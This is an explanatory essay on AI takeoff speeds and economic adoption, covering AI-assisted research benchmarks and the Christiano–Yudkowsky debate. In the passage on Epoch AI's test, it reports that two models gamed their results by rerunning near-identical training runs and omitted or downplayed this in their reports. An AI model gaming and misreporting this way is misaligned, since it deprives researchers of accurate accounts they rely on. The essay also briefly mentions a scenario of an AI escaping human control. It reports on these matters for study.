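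This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts, including the estimate, based on hospitals' experience, that taking over jobs in ordinary offices would take 4 to 16 years. It doesn't show how much shorter the forecasts should be. Hospitals offer a rough comparison, because a subsidy can pay for installation and training, which AI might make cheaper. Payments from Congress made American hospitals adopt electronic records much faster, but it still took eight to ten years. If cheap integration helped an office about as much as the subsidy helped a hospital, adoption would be much faster than in the past but still take years.

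AI might do better than the subsidy because a developer can copy a good AI installer thousands of times, while people need time to become experienced installers, even with funding. AI would probably need to be able to learn on the job first, because every firm has its own odd systems and an installer that forgets a failed attempt will repeat it. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that AI still struggled to learn from experience when playing a complex board game. The lack of this capability may partly explain why integration is slow today. If so, gaining it would make AI both more useful and easier to install.

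An AI can't learn a firm's systems until somebody gives it access, so at least one approval has to come before the AI can help with the others.

### Developers as the first users

AI developers can use a new capability in their own research without waiting for customers. They already have the chips, their staff write software every day, and they don't need a licence to run an experiment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI in January as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that the number of tokens generated per researcher more than doubled with that model.

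More tokens don't necessarily mean more progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better measure, which is how much sooner people reach the same result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't measure the gain from using AI over working without it.

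Developers avoid most of the obstacles that customers face, but not all. OpenAI now reviews each model before its own staff may use it. Researchers also have to wait for experiments, which take computing power.

### How well does AI choose experiments?

An AI that chose better experiments would get more research out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AIs choose experiments, using eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI being tested described each experiment in words and interpreted the results. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiment, so the tested AI's programming skill made little difference to its score.

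Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and compared the AI with the best human attempt. Their main measure is:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the AI needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took a human expert 40 hours. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

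The number of experiments AI needs is falling quickly, but the quality of its final results has improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, that quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

The problems also suited AI because each submission quickly received a reliable score, whereas researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also found that models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

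None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens the result as evidence that AI lacks originality. Most people and most of the better AI attempts combined known methods, which was apparently enough to do well.

TasteVal does not test whether an AI can choose a problem worth solving, which other tests suggest is harder. In Anthropic's test of 92 pairs of proposed AI safety studies, models agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

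### Can AI invent a new method?

Epoch AI tested more of the research process by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to each invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. It had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. Epoch compared each model's technique with one in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

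On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown, and the useful part of the method seemed to come from existing methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's result at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that some would do well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its report barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Researchers therefore had to check everything, so AI-generated research created more work at the next stage, as it has for scientists in other fields.

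Newer models had learned the human technique from their training data but still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but stopped after several poor results.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI had to do | Choose experiments and interpret them | Do a whole research project, from idea to report |
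| What it had to match | The best of at least two attempts by human experts | A successful published technique |
| What the result measures | How much computing time it needed | How much of the technique's gain it achieved |
| Result | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, Fable 5 achieved 2% |

The results are compatible, because an AI can economically improve a score on a problem that somebody else has defined and still fail to invent a valuable new method. Epoch's comparison was also much harder, because people publish the techniques that worked. Most human researchers with the same computing time would probably not have matched the paper either. The tests also used different models, so part of the difference may be because Opus 5.5 is newer.

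In a smaller study, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from more open-ended research. Agents' limits in open-ended research could change quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

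On-the-job learning might help AI with the parts of research it still does badly, since people usually spend years in a laboratory learning which problems are worth solving and which results to distrust. The first developer to have this capability could try it in its own research without any customer's consent. But if the AI produced good ideas faster than the developer could test them, a shortage of chips for experiments would become the next obstacle. The developer would then have to divide its chips between its own research and customers waiting for the same capability.

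## When would fast spread make the change abrupt?

Fast spread makes an economic change abrupt only if the new capability is far better than what people used before. If a developer gives everyone a slightly better model overnight, almost nothing changes the next day. Even a large advance may change the economy gradually if weaker AI, or people doing the parts AI couldn't, had already brought most of the benefit.

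### Why copying doesn't create a jump

AI Impacts thinks it is a mistake to expect a jump in the world's total supply of intelligence just because advanced AI would be easy to copy. Some people expect that jump as soon as the first advanced AI is ready, because its developer could then make many more with little extra effort. AI Impacts calls this the deployment-scaling argument. Almost every product takes much less work to make again than to make the first time, and software is the extreme case, so jumps would be everywhere if easy copying caused them.

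Abrupt changes from fast spread are rare because a new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already widely copied. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which its maker can put on any number of computers. Each computer already has a player that is nearly as good, so its owner gains little by switching and has no reason to hurry. Similarly, the number of people using a new version of an operating system rises sharply on the day of its release, while the number using any operating system hardly changes. Chrome's updates reached 97% of users in three weeks without changing how many people browsed the web.

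Large jumps are uncommon in physical technology too. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years. Some of these events were the start of faster growth. The first large Egyptian pyramid, for example, was far taller than anything before it, and four more record-breaking pyramids followed within about a hundred years.

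### Two instant deployments

Suppose AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks on its own, firms already use it for all of them, and the share has been rising by five percentage points a year. For simplicity, suppose also that AI's work is free and that people divide the remaining tasks among themselves. If AI does a share s of the tasks, output is 1 ÷ (1 − s) times what people could produce alone, or 1.25 times at 20%.

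Two hypothetical new models each reach every user on the day of release. One can do 5% more tasks than the old model, and the other has gained a missing capability.

| | A model that is 5% better | A missing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do alone | From 20% to 21% | From 20% to 60% |
| Progress at the earlier rate | About 10 weeks | 8 years |
| Rise in output | 1.3% | 100% |
| Yearly growth if the same gain took ten years to spread | 0.1% | 7.2% |

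Copying is equally cheap and fast in both cases. The second model doubles output because it cuts the share of tasks people have to do from 80% to 40%. Growth of 7.2% a year would still be very fast for a rich country, but firms and governments would have ten years to adjust. AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a jump that comes from something else, but can hardly cause one itself.

Output would rise more slowly than the numbers imply, because displaced workers would need time to find other useful work and developers might not have the chips to run enough copies.

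A drop-in replacement also differs from AI Impacts' audio player because it would replace a person rather than an earlier program. AI Impacts doubts that overtaking people would cause a jump either, since people vary widely in skill and an AI would overtake them at different times on different tasks. It allows for an exception where an employer has to hire either an AI or a person. This might be common in small firms. If an AI can do nine tenths of a bookkeeper's work, a department with ten clerks might manage with far fewer, but a shop still can't dismiss its only bookkeeper, so the last tenth could matter much more to the shop.

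### Christiano on AI of intermediate ability

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects weaker AI to transform the economy before very powerful AI arrives. He reasons in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that a slightly worse AI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect. He calls a takeoff "slow" if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year.

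Christiano makes the same argument about deployment. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, quotes him as saying that AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy will come between today's AI, which takes years to put to use, and very capable AI, which could start work almost at once. This is his answer to people who may cite that difference as a reason to expect a sudden change.

Suppose a weak AI can do 20% of tasks and takes ten years to spread. After four years, developers release an intermediate AI that can do 40% and takes four years to spread. After eight years, they release a strong AI that can do 60% and takes one year to spread.

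| End of year | Share of tasks AI does, with the intermediate AI | Share without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 8 | 40% | 16% |
| 9 | 60% | 60% |
| Rise in output during year 9 | 50% | 110% |

The strong AI is the same in both columns and spreads equally fast. Without the intermediate AI, output more than doubles in the final year, which Christiano would count as a fast takeoff. With it, output takes the last four years to double, so the takeoff is slow by his test.

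Christiano's answer depends on AI of intermediate ability existing for long enough to matter and on people using it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Christiano's opponent in the debate, doubts that either will happen.

### Yudkowsky on thresholds

Yudkowsky's best example of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether this reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.999, practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. Yudkowsky says that a slightly weaker reactor existed only an hour before the one that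 worked, and that it was useless as a source of power.

Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule, and says that he would be fairly persuaded by equally strong arguments about AI.

The comparison fits some uses of AI much better than others. Yudkowsky was discussing AI that improves AI, where each gain can contribute to the next, as each generation of neutrons does. It doesn't fit an AI that gets a little better at paying invoices, because that improvement doesn't produce more such AIs. The speed of the change also depends on how long each generation takes. A reactor gets through thousands of generations quickly because each lasts a fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took three months to train and improved the next by a factor of 1.001, AI would need about 173 years to become twice as good. An AI could therefore pass the critical point without anyone noticing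 for decades, unless the factor soon rose well above 1.

A threshold can also cause a jump without any feedback. Grace describes how aeroplanes became faster year by year but could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wrights' first machine flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. By the time Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement had raised the average speed to about four times that of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped.

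Travel changed much less suddenly, because regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the North Atlantic began only in 1939. The capability jumped, but its slow spread smoothed out the effect. If an AI capability spread within months, its spread would smooth out the effect much less.

### Institutions that hold back weaker AI

Yudkowsky also objects that slow institutions may keep weaker AI from having much effect before far stronger AI arrives. He thinks much of the delay in deployment comes from regulation, bureaucracy and people being slow to adopt new technology. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference to patients. Flawless AI translation would likewise leave most barriers to trade and hiring abroad in place, because they aren't about language.

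In the example above, the intermediate AI would exist from the fourth year, but hardly anyone would use it. The economy would follow the right-hand column, as if nobody had built that AI.

But an institution that stopped the intermediate AI would presumably try to stop the strong one too. Yudkowsky predicts a sudden change because he expects the strong AI to bypass institutions altogether. In his main scenario, economic growth stays close to its trend until the AI escapes human control and kills everyone. This prediction is about what an AI could do without anyone's permission, so it gives no reason to expect firms to adopt a strong AI faster than a weak one.

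Lifting a restriction could also make a change sudden. Christiano grants that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. Similarly, remote medical consultations soared in 2020 when the authorities suspended the rules that limited them. The longer a restriction lasts while the technology improves, the more there is to catch up on when it ends.

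So far, institutions have held back weaker AI in some fields but not in others. Medicine fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well, but software development doesn't, since programmers adopted agents within months of their release.

### People who do what AI cannot

Human workers can also make the change more gradual. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Richard Ngo argues that AI's effects should have few thresholds because people will do whatever AI can't yet do. When an AI gains a skill, it takes over work a person was already doing, so the whole process improves only a little.

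Yudkowsky accepts something like this, but he is more pessimistic about growth. He expects that, until AI becomes extremely powerful, people will build mostly human businesses in which AI does one task, take the profit and attempt nothing more ambitious. Ngo's argument gives a reason to think a sudden jump is less likely at each step. But Christiano's view also requires the steps to produce much growth before strong AI arrives, and the argument doesn't show that they would.

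People can't make up for every ability an AI lacks. AI Impacts points out that if a computer is fast but can't drive safely, there is no way to give its speed to a human driver. Suppose an AI at a bank can spot a fraudulent payment in one second, but a member of staff takes ten minutes to confirm each case. Making the AI twice as fast would save only half a second. Removing the person would make the process about 600 times faster, perhaps fast enough to stop the money before it left the bank. If staff no longer had to check every payment, the department could also suddenly handle far more of them.

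Christiano replies that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be adding only modestly to its output. The bank could let the AI block small payments without human review in the first year and larger ones later, so that the average delay fell in stages. Yudkowsky doesn't think this is how horses left transport or how people left the game of Go. Who is right about a particular process probably depends on whether anyone can separate its easy cases from its hard ones. Payments are easy to divide by size, but a self-driving car on a public road may meet a hard case at any moment.

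### From idea to product, and money spent in advance

Software might progress less smoothly than machines even before anyone adopts it. The inventor of an engine has to solve many small problems of materials and manufacture, so the first version is often only a little better than the best existing engine, or no better. A programmer can leave most such details to the processor and the operating system, so a good idea can quickly become a good product, and users may see the whole improvement at once. An AI that could fit itself into a firm would shorten development further, because the developer would have less work to do on menus and connections to other software.

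The usual reply is that new methods start out worse than the old ones, and that in an important field people notice the new methods and invest in them well before they catch up. Christiano describes this as two curves that cross. Suppose AI's output starts at 1% of what people produce and doubles every year, while human output stays the same. Total output grows by 1% in the first year, 14% in the fifth and 39% in the seventh. The economy changes enormously, but anyone tracking AI's output has several years' warning.

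Christiano expects competing developers to find and use most of the easy gains before the technology matters much. He admits that progress is easier in areas where people have spent little, so a small team can still make a surprising advance there. In 2021 he estimated that spending on AI research was about $10 billion a year, and he expected something more like trillions before the largest changes. The size of the largest cloud companies' spending in 2026 suggests that AI is no longer a neglected field, although that money is for equipment and buildings rather than research.

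Heavy investment can also reduce a jump in value for money, as with AI Impacts' imaginary gun, whose price rose along with its usefulness. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may be a real example. Weight for weight, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power over roughly a thousand years, according to Grace, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. But the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts sees no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar.

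This part of the argument is weaker when applied to AI, because copies are cheap. The gun-makers pay the extra cost for every gun, whereas an AI developer pays for the research once. If a capability cost $100 billion to develop and 100 million workers used it, the research would cost $1,000 per worker. If the capability saved each worker $10,000 a year, users could still see a large jump in value, at least once competition had brought the price down. Early investment is therefore less likely to smooth the change by using up the gains than by producing weaker versions sooner.

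### The conditions, and on-the-job learning

Fast spread would make an economic change abrupt if four things were true.

1. The new capability can do far more than existing tools can with people helping them.
2. Weaker versions have not been in wide use for long, because nobody had built them or because something kept them out.
3. Most potential users can put it to work within about a year.
4. The steps that people still have to do don't hold up everything else.

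The second condition doesn't require a discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson's earlier guess was that AI would take three years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%. If progress were even, it would get from 20% to 60% in about 18 months. For a firm that takes five years to reorganise, that would be little different from a single jump.

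On-the-job learning may meet the first condition. When an AI doesn't learn, people can compensate by explaining the job to it each time, but this takes up much of the time the AI saves. Suppose a task takes a clerk 20 minutes. With the AI's help, she spends 15 minutes explaining and three checking, so she saves two. If the AI remembered how the firm does things, she would only need to check its work and would save 17. Patel's experience suggests that this problem occurs in practice. He reports on the Dwarkesh Podcast blog (2025) that he spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own production work and found it hard to get humanlike labour out of the models.

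The second condition is more doubtful. If better notes cut the explanation from 15 minutes to ten and then to five, the clerk's saving would rise from two minutes to seven and then twelve, with no jump. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context windows and stored notes can do most of what is needed in practice. Changing a model's parameters while it works is much harder, because the model usually forgets things it knew, or a day's work supplies too little data for more than a tiny change. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares the likely development of on-the-job learning to that of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its input, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. Developers also have strong reason to pay for partial versions of on-the-job learning, because so many people name it as the missing ability.

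*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the best reason to expect a more sudden change. AI already has two very large memories, its parameters and its context window, but no link between them. If a single method connected them well, much of AI's existing ability might become useful at once, much as aircraft speed became useful when range reached 1,600 miles. According to the essay, such methods may be closer than most people assume, though they would have to work at a much larger scale.

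Even then, most offices would not meet the third condition if past software is a fair guide. On the earlier estimate, it would take 4 to 16 years for half of ordinary offices to hand jobs over to an AI that could learn them. Suppose the capability raised the share of tasks AI could do from 20% to 60%. Half of that gain is 20 points, which even over four years would be only five points a year, the same as the trend before the capability arrived. The change would be much faster than that only if the AI did much of its own installation.

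Programming is the most likely exception, because programmers already use agents, can test the results quickly and need few approvals. Other occupations might follow at different times. If an economy consisted of ten occupations of equal size, and each changed completely within a year, one after another, the change would be abrupt within each occupation but take ten years across the whole economy.
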